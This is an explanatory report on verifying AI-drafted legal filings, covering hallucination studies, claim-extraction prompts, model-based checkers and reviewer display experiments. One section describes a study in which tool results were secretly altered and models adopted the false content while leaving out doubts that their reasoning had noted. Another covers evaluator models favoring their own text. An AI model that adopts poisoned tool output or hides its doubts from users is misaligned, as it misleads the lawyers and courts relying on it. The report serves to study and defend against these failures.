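Citators mostly come with paid subscriptions, and CourtListener has no information on whether a case is still good law. According to Hicks, Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare. Until it is ready, people who represent themselves can check for free that a case exists but often have no easy way to learn whether a court has overruled it.

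### Real documents, misread

Most legal research products now use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for documents related to the user's question, adds their text to the prompt, and has the model write an answer from them. The model invents less because it can copy a citation from the prompt instead of reconstructing it from training. Vendors still present retrieval as the answer to hallucination. *Even as hallucinations show up in legal filings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes connectors that Anthropic released in May 2026, designed to make Claude draw on Westlaw, CourtListener and a firm's own documents instead of its memory.

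But the search can return the wrong document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It returned Luther v. Locke, a real case decided by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther. The model can also misread the right document. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in Robers v. United States about what counts as returning part of a fraudulent loan.

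Magesh and colleagues asked three commercial products just over 200 legal questions between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to over 60 percent of the questions, so its lower hallucination rate partly reflects how often it didn't answer. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links led to real documents.

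These figures are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study came before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw released CoCounsel in August 2025. The closest later test is by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products. Vals did the research in the first three weeks of July, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that on 210 questions, three legal products scored between 79 and 81 percent for accuracy, ChatGPT scored 80 percent, and lawyers working without AI scored 71 percent. The legal products scored higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources, 76 percent to 70 percent.

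The two studies used different questions and grading, and an answer can lose accuracy points without containing anything invented, so the figures of 33 percent and 20 percent don't show that hallucination fell. More importantly, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part in the later test, and vLex, another large vendor, withdrew before publication. The test gives no error rate for the successors to the products that Magesh and colleagues examined.

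More recent evidence shows that misreading continues, but not how common it is. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes case-law problems that the legal software company Harvey chose because leading models failed them even with search tools, so they can't give an overall failure rate. In Harvey's later test of AI-written briefs, which Hicks summarizes, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

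Courts have started to see errors from AI products backed by legal databases. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit removed a Kentucky lawyer, Steven Howe, from a drug defendant's appeal. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* (2026) reports that Howe had used Westlaw's CoCounsel to prepare two briefs containing quotations found in no legal authority. The AI Incident Database (2026) also lists misleading descriptions of authorities. A simple text search would have exposed the false quotations, but someone would have had to read the cases to catch the misleading descriptions.

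Reading the case may not be enough either. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether an authority supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the case and the status of the source. If a trial court in another state decided Harlow, the tenant's judge doesn't have to follow it. A program can easily look up which court decided Harlow, but a lawyer has to judge how much weight the decision deserves.

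### A second model as the checker

Many models miss errors in their own text. Checking with a second model avoids this problem, and the second model may have information the first lacks. It helps less when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false citations. If their errors are independent, 4 percent get past both. If the second accepts 60 percent of the false citations that the first accepted, 12 percent get past both.

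Different models make some of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, so if a firm pairs the two best models on the market, their errors may be less independent than it expects.

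Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found a similar pattern in law. He gave models 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing a case, and asked them to choose the holding the case was cited for. In 1,670 of the passages, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these." Six general-purpose models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those items. In one example, involving In re Bernal, all six picked the same wrong holding, so a lawyer who compared their answers would have found no disagreement.

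Demir also tested four "decision models," which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30 percent of the items with no right answer. It also chose "none of these" in 26 percent of the items that did have one, compared with fewer than 8 percent for every general model. That is probably a good trade for a court filing, because an unnecessary "none" leads only to an extra lookup, while a wrong holding can lead to a sanction.

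Pairing a general model with a decision model worked better than using either alone. When Demir accepted the best general model's answer only if a decision model agreed, and sent disputed items to a person, wrong citations fell by half. Disagreement between models is therefore useful for deciding what to read first, though agreement proves little. The models had only the passage that cited the case, and the general ones ran at low reasoning settings. A checker with the cited opinion in its prompt should do better.

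Models can also favor text like their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own summaries from those written by people or other models, and rated their own higher even when human readers saw no difference in quality. Models that were better at recognizing their own text favored it more. The study tested quality ratings, and this bias may matter less when the checker has to point to a sentence in an opinion. Still, using a checker from a different developer is an easy precaution.

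The best evidence for model checkers comes from a system that used a search engine. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model split long answers into single facts, rewrite each one to make sense on its own, run Google searches, and decide whether the results supported it. On about 16,000 facts, the system agreed with human annotators 72 percent of the time. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged the system right in 76 of them. It also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators. But the annotators were crowd workers, and most biographical facts are easier to check with a web search than what a court held.

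Liu and colleagues ran a harder test with legal sources. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added some false holdings that models had written, and gave the models they tested a legal database and web search. With these tools, GPT-5 found 84 percent of the errors, up from 58 percent without them, and 83 percent of the misrepresented holdings. But only 41 percent of the passages it flagged contained a known error, and it raised about 122 false alarms for every 100 known errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, caught about 63 of every 100 errors and raised about 20 false alarms.

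Which checker is better depends on what the lawyer will read afterward. If she will open every source anyway, GPT-5's false alarms waste little time and its extra catches are valuable. If she will read only what the checker flags, even GPT-5 leaves 16 of every 100 errors undetected. Real drafts probably also contain fewer errors than the test excerpts, half of which had one planted, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags. But the checkers also found more than ten citation mistakes that people had made in the original briefs.

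### When the checker's tool is wrong

A checker with search tools can also fail because a tool returns a false result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested this by secretly altering what tools returned to 14 models. They changed the answer in web search results, put false claims in document summaries written by a second model, and changed the numbers returned by running code. They then counted how often the false content appeared in the final answer.

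When the alterations were plausible, the models adopted the false content 68 percent of the time for search, 40 percent for summaries and 36 percent for code. On questions that models could answer correctly without a tool, a false search result replaced the right answer 56 percent of the time. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving altered results. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8, adopted false search results about half the time on a smaller set of questions.

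The models' reasoning sometimes contained doubts that their answers left out. When two versions of Qwen adopted a false result from code, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict 88 to 96 percent of the time and often included the correct number. Two GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, though the researchers could see only summaries of their reasoning. Across the search and code tests, 4.2 percent of the answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user. The figure was 1.5 percent without Meta's Muse, which gave warnings fairly often after searches.

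Yang and colleagues deliberately altered the results, so their figures don't measure how often legal databases mislead a model. But an outdated citator entry or a badly scanned opinion could mislead one too. Telling six of the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption of the altered results only from 75 to 70 percent for search and from 40 to 30 percent for code. A legal team would do better to have the software show reviewers the database's result directly, so that a model's summary can't hide a mismatch.

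### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics is the best case for letting a machine certify a claim. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel applies fixed rules of logic and accepts the proof only if every step follows from them. Programmers have also written independent checkers for Lean proofs, so mathematicians don't have to rely on the kernel alone. A model may have failed thousands of times before finding a proof, but its unreliability doesn't matter because these programs check the proof itself.

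The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, because subtraction there has to return a natural number. Someone who forgets this can write a theorem that looks familiar but means something else. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion.

People therefore still have to check the statement. Before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. The mathematicians who finished formalizing a difficult theorem of Peter Scholze's in 2022 included examples in their code so that others could see that the definitions behaved as expected. Lean greatly reduces the human work, from following a long proof to reading one statement and its definitions.

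A legal claim comes near this standard when its inputs are fixed and an ordinary program can apply an explicit rule to them. For example, a program can match a quotation against the full text of an opinion, check that a contract's reference to "Section 8(c)" leads to an existing section, or check that the damages in a table add up to the total. Looking up a citation comes close to these checks, at least when it finds a match.

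Software can calculate a filing deadline correctly every time if it has the correct calendar. Under the federal rules, a lawyer skips the day of the event, counts every day after it, and, if the last day falls on a weekend or legal holiday, moves the deadline to the next day that is neither. A 14-day period that begins with an order on November 12, 2026, ends on Thanksgiving, so the deadline moves to Friday, November 27. If the court sits in a state that makes that Friday a holiday, the deadline is Monday, November 30. A person still has to confirm the date of the order and that 14 days is the right period.

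In *Catala* (2021), Merigoux and colleagues introduced a programming language for writing entire statutes as code, which lawyers and programmers check together against the legal text. When they translated the French rules on family benefits, they found a bug in the government's software. The method suits benefits and taxes, where the law describes a calculation.

Most claims in a brief can't be translated this way. In the tenant's motion, a program can confirm that March 4 is eleven days after February 21 and find both dates in the file. But the draft's claim that the landlord had "learned of the sublease" by February 21 rests on an email. If the landlord wrote "I see you have sublet the apartment," the email clearly supports the claim. If it wrote "I met your roommate today," someone has to decide whether that amounts to knowledge of a sublease, and the other side's lawyer will probably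 disagree.

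## How can a prompt turn a draft into a list of claims to confirm?

Before a person or a program can check a motion, someone has to list the separate claims it makes. A model can do this in seconds. The methods come mostly from research on measuring hallucination, which aimed to score a model's answers automatically, so a legal team has to change some of them.

Min and colleagues set the pattern with *FActScore* (2023), a way of scoring long answers. The method splits an answer into atomic facts, meaning short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compares each fact with a chosen source. The score for an answer is

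(atomic facts that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in the answer).

If the source supports 17 of an answer's 20 atomic facts, the answer scores 85 percent. When sentences are split into atomic facts, the grader doesn't have to call a half-true sentence "partly supported."

The score ignores whatever an answer leaves out, so a model that writes five safe facts and stops can get 100 percent. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the method: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact matters equally, and the items in the source don't conflict or overlap. None of these holds for a brief, because lawyers argue about what a case supports, a false holding matters more than a misspelled street name, and courts contradict each other. A legal team can still use the method to split a draft into separate facts, but the score would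 mean little.

### How Claimify extracts claims

Splitting a draft into claims is harder than it looks. In an example from Microsoft's blog post *Claimify*, GPT-4o wrote an overview of problems in emerging markets, and a simple prompt then extracted 30 claims from it. Several were opinions that nobody could check, such as the need for "comprehensive strategies." The claims left out the overview's statement that experts expected Argentina's annual inflation to exceed 300 percent. The overview also reported a UN finding that contaminated water had made people ill in Derna, Libya, but the prompt reduced this to a claim that the UN had found contaminated water. Another claim was that Afghanistan had faced challenges "similar to those in Libya," without naming the challenges.

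*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, a Microsoft Research system designed to avoid these faults. Ordinary software first splits the text into sentences and attaches context to each, such as the preceding sentences and headings. A language model then processes each sentence in three stages.

In the selection stage, the model picks out content that someone could check. It discards advice, speculation and opinion, and cuts them from sentences that also contain facts. For example, one sentence says an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. The model removes "mind blowing speeds" and keeps the rotation rate.

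The next step is disambiguation, in which the model uses context to decide what an ambiguous sentence means. A sentence that credits AI with progress in clean energy and farming at two companies could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context shows that one company builds solar panels and the other reduces farms' water use, the model concludes that each did one. It chooses a reading only if a group of readers would probably agree on it. Otherwise, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if parts of it are clear.

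In the last stage, decomposition, the model splits what remains into claims that each make sense on their own. It puts square brackets around words it has inferred from the context, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]," because inferred words are less reliable than the original text.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, using GPT-4o for all four. To measure coverage, they had GPT-4o break each sentence into elements, label each element as checkable or not, and decide whether the claims captured it. When they reviewed 80 sentences themselves, they agreed with 97 percent of GPT-4o's coverage labels. They also measured how many claims followed from the text and how many kept enough context for a fair check.

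| Method | Checkable elements captured | Uncheckable elements left out | Claims that follow from the text | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% | 99.0% | 80.6% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% | 89.1% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% | 96.6% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 78.3% |

Claimify had the best overall balance, but a lawyer might weigh the results differently, because a missing row might hide a false holding, while a useless row takes only a few seconds to dismiss. That counts heavily against VeriScore, which missed 44 percent of the checkable elements, and somewhat in favor of DnD, which missed the fewest. But a reviewer using DnD would more often check claims that are not in the draft, because about 3,000 of its 27,717 claims did not follow from the text, compared with about 120 of Claimify's 12,406.

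SAFE, a system that Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind paired with web searches, extracted at least one claim from 99.5 percent of the sentences that contained one, but it missed about one checkable element in eight. A claim list can therefore have a row for nearly every sentence and still omit many details that need checking.

These were chatbot answers, not briefs. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a current one would probably miss less. Microsoft uses Claimify only for research and doesn't sell it, so a legal team that wants something similar has to build it or write a prompt.

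Claimify also drops opinions and ambiguous sentences, and both choices would be wrong for a motion. Dropping opinions would remove the motion's legal conclusions, which the other side will attack. In the emerging markets example, it was unclear whether the UN or the writer thought the illnesses showed a need for better water management, so Claimify excluded the whole sentence, including its finding about illness. Excluding ambiguous sentences is reasonable when software will judge each claim, since a misread claim leads to a wrong verdict, but it makes more sense to show the ambiguity when a person will read the list.

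### A prompt for legal drafts

The prompt below keeps Claimify's stages but puts doubtful sentences on the list instead of dropping them. A lawyer would paste it into a new conversation, followed by the draft, with its sentences numbered, and any source documents she has. A team should test the prompt on its own drafts before relying on it.

> List every claim in the numbered draft below so that a person can check it. Do not judge whether the claims are true, and do not revise the draft. Use a table with these columns: Claim, Place, Kind, Source, Source passage, Action, Decision.
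>
> 1. Under Place, give the sentence number. Every sentence number must appear in the table. If a sentence contains nothing to check, write "no claim" and give the reason.
> 2. Write each claim as a full sentence that makes sense without the draft. Put any words you add in square brackets.
> 3. Put each claim in its own row, but keep every condition, exception and attribution with the claim it limits.
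> 4. If a sentence has more than one reasonable reading, write "ambiguous" and give the readings without choosing between them.
> 5. Include claims that the draft implies, such as that a cited case exists, supports the sentence and is still good law.
> 6. Under Kind, write "fact," "law" or "judgment." If in doubt, write "judgment."
> 7. Under Source, name the supplied document you used for the row. If you used none, write "none," even if you are sure of the claim.
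> 8. Under Source passage, copy the relevant words exactly. If the source is "none," write "none."
> 9. Under Action, name the document the person must open and what to look for in it.
> 10. Leave Decision empty. Do not write "verified," "confirmed," "accurate" or anything similar in any column.

The opening lines tell the model not to revise the draft, because an edited draft would no longer match the list and the edits could add unlisted claims. The sentence numbers in the first instruction let a program or a person quickly see whether the model skipped a sentence. The model must give a reason when it decides a sentence has nothing to check, so that someone can overrule that decision.

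Standalone claims let two colleagues divide the list without both having to read the whole motion. The brackets show them which words the model supplied. Conditions have to stay with their claims because a legal rule without its condition is usually a different rule. The drafter knows what she meant by an ambiguous sentence, but she should probably rewrite it because the judge could misread it too.

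Without the fifth instruction, a model might list only what the draft states outright. The label under Kind helps a team decide who should check the row. A paralegal can compare a date with a bank record, but a lawyer has to decide whether a breach was serious enough to end a lease.

The word "none" marks claims that rest on the model's memory rather than on a document. Such a claim may be true, but nothing supports it yet. When a claim does come with an exact passage, a program can search the source for those words. The law firm Steptoe reports in its column on legal AI that Thomson Reuters is promoting a rebuilt CoCounsel in which each citation links to a source the lawyer can open. But a working link shows only that the source exists, so the Action column has to give the person a specific question to check in the opinion, so that she knows when she has finished.

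The prompt bans the word "verified" so that the model can't certify its own claims in the list. If the model could fill in the Decision column, a reviewer could approve a claim by doing nothing. A program can easily enforce this instruction by rejecting any table that contains the forbidden words.

### One paragraph of a motion

Take the next paragraph of the tenant's motion, which names the parties. They are invented, like the case it cites.

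> (1) Gullwing Properties gave Ms. Teasel notice on April 2 and told her to leave within 14 days. (2) A landlord must allow 30 days when the tenant can cure the breach (Bramble v. Otter Lane Holdings, 2019). (3) The notice was therefore void.

Suppose the lawyer supplies a copy of the landlord's notice but not the opinion in Bramble. A model might return this table:

| Claim | Place | Kind | Source | Source passage | Action | Decision |
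|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gullwing Properties gave Ms. Teasel notice [that it was ending her lease] on April 2. Ambiguous: "gave" could mean sent or delivered. | 1 | Fact | Notice | "April 2" | Find proof of when Gullwing sent the notice and when Teasel received it | |
| The notice told Ms. Teasel to leave within 14 days. | 1 | Fact | Notice | "leave the apartment within 14 days of receiving this letter" | Compare the period with the notice | |
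| Bramble v. Otter Lane Holdings is a 2019 decision. | 2 | Law | None | None | Look up the case in a court database and check the year | |
| Bramble holds that a landlord must allow 30 days when the tenant can cure the breach. | 2 | Law | None | None | Open the opinion and read the holding and any exceptions | |
| Bramble is still good law. [Implied by the citation] | 2 | Law | None | None | Run a citator and read any later decision it flags | |
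| Gullwing's notice [to Ms. Teasel] was void. | 3 | Judgment | None | None | Have a lawyer read the notice and Bramble and decide | |

Four of the six rows have no source, so the lawyer can see that most of the paragraph's law comes from the model's memory. The first row is also more useful than a simple match would have been. The notice has "April 2" printed on it, but if it reached Teasel on April 5, the 14 days began then. A reviewer who only compared the two dates would have confirmed the claim and missed the possible later start.

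### Claims missing from the list

The table leaves out two claims that the argument depends on. The first is that Teasel could cure her breach, perhaps by ending the sublease. This matters because the 30-day rule applies only when the tenant can cure the breach. The second is that a notice with too short a period is void. A court might instead treat the notice as valid but give her the full 30 days. If either claim is false, the argument fails even though someone has confirmed the first five rows.

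A careful lawyer would probably notice both problems when she reached the last row, but a hurried one might see five confirmed claims and conclude that the sixth follows from them.

An omitted claim goes into the filing as if someone had approved it. The reviewer never sees a row for it, and the signer sees a list with every decision filled in. If coverage is *c* and the reviewer's detection rate is *d*, the share of false claims that survive is

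1 − *c* × *d*,

as long as false claims are no more likely than true ones to be missing. Suppose a brief contains 200 claims, of which 10 are false. With coverage of 87.6 percent, which is Claimify's figure for elements, the list will contain 8.8 of the false claims on average. A reviewer who rejects 90 percent of those lets 0.9 through, but another 1.2 never reached her. More careful reading of the list would not catch any of these.

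The sentence numbers reveal only sentences that the model skipped entirely. To find gaps within a sentence, the team can have the model also copy the exact words of the draft that each claim comes from. A program can then highlight those words, and the reviewer can check the rest. Highlighting would not reveal the missing assumptions in the Bramble paragraph, because the draft doesn't state them. A second prompt could have the model list what else must be true for the conclusion in each judgment row to follow. *cite-check*, a tool written for product lawyers at GitHub, ties each legal risk it identifies to two sources, one for the law and one for the facts, because the conclusion fails if either does. Requiring both sources for the last row would lead a lawyer to look for evidence that Teasel could have ended the sublease.

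Another remedy is to have a second model make its own list and then merge the two, though both models may miss some of the same claims and someone has to remove the duplicates. The team also needs to measure how much its lists leave out, because omissions can't be seen from a list alone. Until then, it should treat any part of the draft that has no row in the list as unconfirmed.

### Claims that lose their meaning

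Splitting a sentence further makes each row easier to check, but only up to a point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but someone could also extract "California exists." They cite earlier research suggesting that finer splitting does not consistently improve fact-checking, so they did not score methods on how finely each one splits sentences.

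Splitting a true sentence can also produce false claims. Microsoft's example is a sentence saying that cars and trucks together are the largest source of greenhouse gases from transportation. It doesn't follow that cars alone are the largest source, or that trucks are. In the tenant's motion, Harlow concerns a landlord who takes rent knowing of a breach. If a row omits "knowing of a breach," the reviewer will find that the opinion doesn't go that far and may reject a correct sentence. It is worse if the omitted detail is an error, because the reviewer might confirm the row and miss it. This could happen if the draft wrongly claimed that Harlow applies even when the landlord knew nothing of the breach.

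Metropolitansky and Larson tested how often lost context matters by writing a fuller version of each claim, searching for evidence on both versions, and comparing the results. One of their examples is "John Smith supports government regulations," which comes from a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles. A search might find that Smith opposes regulation of something else, which would make the claim look false even though the original sentence was true.

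When checked with Google searches, the short and full versions of Claimify's claims got different verdicts 11.5 percent of the time. In another 7.9 percent of cases, both passed, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For instance, a search for "Miller has been described as an architect" might find a man who designs buildings, when the original sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy. Lawyers face a similar risk with case names, since many unrelated decisions share a name. Some of these differences probably come from inconsistent searches, and a person with the draft open should do better than an automated search.

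A workable rule is to split a sentence only where a reviewer could confirm one part and reject the other, and to keep the original sentence easy to consult. The rule also helps prevent splitting too little. For example, "Gullwing sent the notice on April 2 and Teasel received it on April 5" needs two rows, because a reviewer who finds a postmark for the first date might confirm both dates if they shared a row.

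The model also needs enough of the draft to interpret each sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson gave Claimify only a few preceding sentences as context, and they expected that more context would help with long bulleted lists. "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a description of what a company has done, depending on the line that introduces the list. A complaint with 60 numbered allegations under one heading has the same problem. Current models can process a whole brief at once, so there is little reason to send them isolated paragraphs.

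### Legal conclusions that look like facts

"Gullwing waived its right to terminate on March 4" is a legal conclusion, but it is harder to recognize as one than "The notice was void" because it looks like an event with a date. The bank record shows only that Gullwing cashed a check on March 4. The judge has to decide whether cashing it waived the right. If the model labels the sentence a fact and cites the bank record, a paralegal could confirm it in good faith.

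The rule that doubtful claims count as judgments should catch some of these. A program can catch more by flagging words that often signal a legal conclusion, such as "waived," "breached," "void," "material" and "reasonable," and sending those rows to a lawyer, though it will also flag some harmless sentences. It is often better to split the claim into two rows, one for the cashed check and one for its legal effect.

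A sentence can also mix a court's words with the drafter's interpretation. Suppose the motion contains the sentence "The court noted the landlord's delay, confirming that the notice was improper." Either the court found the notice improper or the drafter inferred it from the remark about delay. The same ambiguity led Claimify to drop the sentence about the UN. In a brief, such a sentence could misrepresent the decision, so the list should give both readings and someone should check them against the court's opinion.

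### Source passages that the model invents

A model can invent quotations in a claim list, just as it can in a brief. Suppose it doesn't follow the instruction to write "none" and instead fills in the passage for Bramble with two plausible sentences about curing a breach. The claim now looks better supported than it did in the draft, and a reviewer who compares it with the passage will find that they match, because the model wrote both.

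The remedy is to have software copy the passages. It works like this:

1. A program numbers the paragraphs of every source document before the model sees them.
2. In each row, the model gives only a document and a paragraph number, such as "Notice, paragraph 3."
3. The program copies that paragraph into the table.
4. If the document or paragraph doesn't exist, the program writes "not found" and leaves the row without a passage.

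The model can still choose the wrong paragraph, but the reviewer then sees real text that doesn't fit the claim. It can also miss an exception in the next paragraph, so she still needs access to the whole document. Anthropic's Citations feature works similarly, tying claims in a model's answer to passages in documents the user supplied. A lawyer using only a chat window can get much of the benefit by searching the source for each passage herself.

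A prompt can also help keep invented authorities out of the draft. *Brief Drafting*, a guide with prompts for writing briefs, tells the model to leave the placeholder [CITATION NEEDED] wherever a case should go. The lawyer then fills the gaps from her own research. This prevents the model from inventing a citation, but the model can still state a rule that no authority supports.

### Claude for Legal

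In May 2026 Anthropic released Claude for Legal, a set of open-source plugins that apply a similar idea in the draft itself. Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* announced 12 plugins for different practice areas, each a package of instructions for Claude, and more than 20 connectors to outside databases and software. One plugin handles litigation, including drafting briefs.

Anthropic's *litigation-legal* explains how the plugin of the same name marks citations. If Claude retrieves a case through a research connector such as CourtListener, the citation carries a tag naming that source. A citation from the model's own knowledge or a web search gets the tag [verify] or [verify-pinpoint], where the second is presumably for a doubtful page reference. When no research tool is connected, every citation gets a [verify] tag, and a reviewer note above the document records that the sources are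 unverified.

Three other markers correspond roughly to the kinds of claim in the prompt above. [CITE] marks a place where a lawyer must supply or confirm a legal authority, [VERIFY] marks a fact that nobody has yet confirmed against its source, and [SME VERIFY] marks a judgment for a lawyer qualified in the field. Under the guide, any draft with unresolved markers is unfinished, "regardless of how polished it reads." Anthropic's *draft*, another set of instructions, helps law school clinics write documents such as asylum applications and answers to eviction suits, and it tells the model to flag missing facts and never guess them.

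Unlike entries in a separate table, these markers sit beside the words they concern, so they stay with a paragraph when someone copies it into another document. A program can also count them and block a filing while any remain. A supervising lawyer can see from the reviewer note at the top of the page that the research behind the document needs checking from the beginning.

Citations without a [verify] tag are the weak point. Retrieving Bramble from CourtListener would show only that the case exists, although Anthropic's guide describes the connectors as the difference between "a verified citation" and one the lawyer has to check. A lawyer who checks only the items tagged [verify] could miss a misstated holding or a later decision that overruled the case.

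The tags may also be wrong. According to Anthropic's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide for people who edit the plugins, most of that work involves prompts, not application code. That suggests the model writes the tags by following instructions, in which case it could attach a CourtListener tag to a case it remembered from training. A firm could guard against this by logging what each connector returns and having a program check every source tag against the log.

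In its deployment guide, Anthropic expects lawyers to review and approve the output before it goes further, and advises firms to hold weekly check-ins during a trial period to learn about problems such as hallucinated citations. A firm that uses the plugins could have a program turn each marker into a row of a claim list. The list should also have a row for every citation with a source tag. Each of these rows should include the questions of what the case held and whether it is still good law, and the decision should stay blank until someone has read the opinion.

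## What should the reviewer see beside each claim?

Once a row in the claim list names the source that would settle a claim, the software could show the reviewer the whole opinion, a few passages from it, or a model's explanation of why the claim is right or wrong. The explanation is the quickest to read, but people who read one tend to miss more errors.

### Full text, passages or an explanation

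The most direct comparison is *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The researchers gave 162 members of the public three online articles about threatened animals and five AI-generated answers about each. Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect. About 30 percent were wrong, because the researchers had mixed in plausible false answers written by a model. One article reported that leaving food out for predators cut attacks on the nests of the capercaillie, a large Scottish grouse, from 53 percent to 22 percent. The false version reported a 35 percent rise in breeding success and a 70 percent drop in predator sightings.

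A third of the participants could open and search the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that shared the most important words with the answer. The rest saw an explanation, which the researchers said came from a different AI that had checked the answer.

| What the reviewer saw | Seconds per judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
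| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The last column is the reason not to choose the explanation. The group that saw it accepted 86.5 percent of the answers, but only about 70 percent were right, so the group must have accepted a lot of wrong ones. A manager who looked only at the first two columns of figures would probably choose the explanation, because the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant and it took little more than half as long as the full article. The times cover only correct judgments.

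### How similar accuracy can hide missed errors

The published averages are enough to estimate each group's detection rate, the share of wrong answers that reviewers rejected. Accuracy counts the right answers they accepted plus the wrong answers they rejected. Acceptance counts the right answers they accepted plus the wrong answers they accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes the right answers. If exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong, the detection rate *d* is

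*d* = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

For the explanation group, this gives 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 40 percent. The table applies the same calculation to all three groups. These are estimates from the averages, not figures that Irons and colleagues published.

| What the reviewer saw | Detection rate | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | Right answers rejected, per 100 answers |
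|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 8 | 6 |
| Three passages | 81% | 6 | 11 |
| AI explanation | 40% | 18 | 1 |

The two groups' accuracy looks similar because the explanation group made 19 mistakes per 100 answers and the passage group made 17. But nearly all of the explanation group's mistakes were errors it missed, while most of the passage group's were false alarms, which do less harm in a court filing.

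Accuracy is even more misleading when errors are rarer. Take the brief from the previous section, with 200 claims of which 10 are false, and suppose each display affects reviewers as it did in the experiment. Reviewers with explanations would judge about 95 percent of the claims correctly, compared with 90 percent for those with the full text and 84 percent for those with passages. But they would let through about six of the ten false claims, compared with three for those with the full text and two for those with passages. Reviewers with passages would wrongly reject about 30 true claims, compared with four for those with explanations, and would take roughly 25 minutes longer to finish the list. Most lawyers would surely accept those drawbacks to keep four more false claims out of a filing.

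Irons and colleagues also tested accuracy on the wrong answers directly, and the explanation group did significantly worse than the other two groups. The advantage of passages over the full article is less certain, because people who saw passages were more likely to reject answers in general, including right ones.

Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. All three groups rated their confidence in their own judgments at just over 4 out of 5. Those who read explanations didn't trust them any more than the others trusted their articles or passages. But they trusted the AI that had written the answers more than the other groups did, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the full-article group and 4.3 for the passage group.

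The experiment differs from legal review because the participants had little at stake and read easy articles written for the public. A lawyer who has to sign the brief should be more careful, though court opinions are also much harder to read. A bigger problem is that the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, while participants expected it to say whether it thought the answer was correct. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, was also small. Despite its instructions, it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong, and a stronger model that was free to disagree would do so far more often.

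The 40 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast for a current legal product and is better read as a rough measure of what happens when an explanation supports a false claim. Any checker will produce such explanations for the errors it fails to recognize, and the human reviewer is the last protection against those errors.

### Answers that no single passage settles

Two of the five questions about each article, on the study's location and the technology it used, had short answers. The other three asked for lists or summaries, such as the threats to the animal. What the reviewers saw made no significant difference to their accuracy on the short answers. On the longer answers, reviewers who saw the full article were the most accurate. They were significantly more accurate than those who saw the explanation, while their advantage over those who saw the passages was suggestive but could have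 been due to chance. The passage group also accepted fewer of the longer answers, perhaps because people rejected answers that the three paragraphs didn't settle. The researchers called this part of the analysis exploratory.

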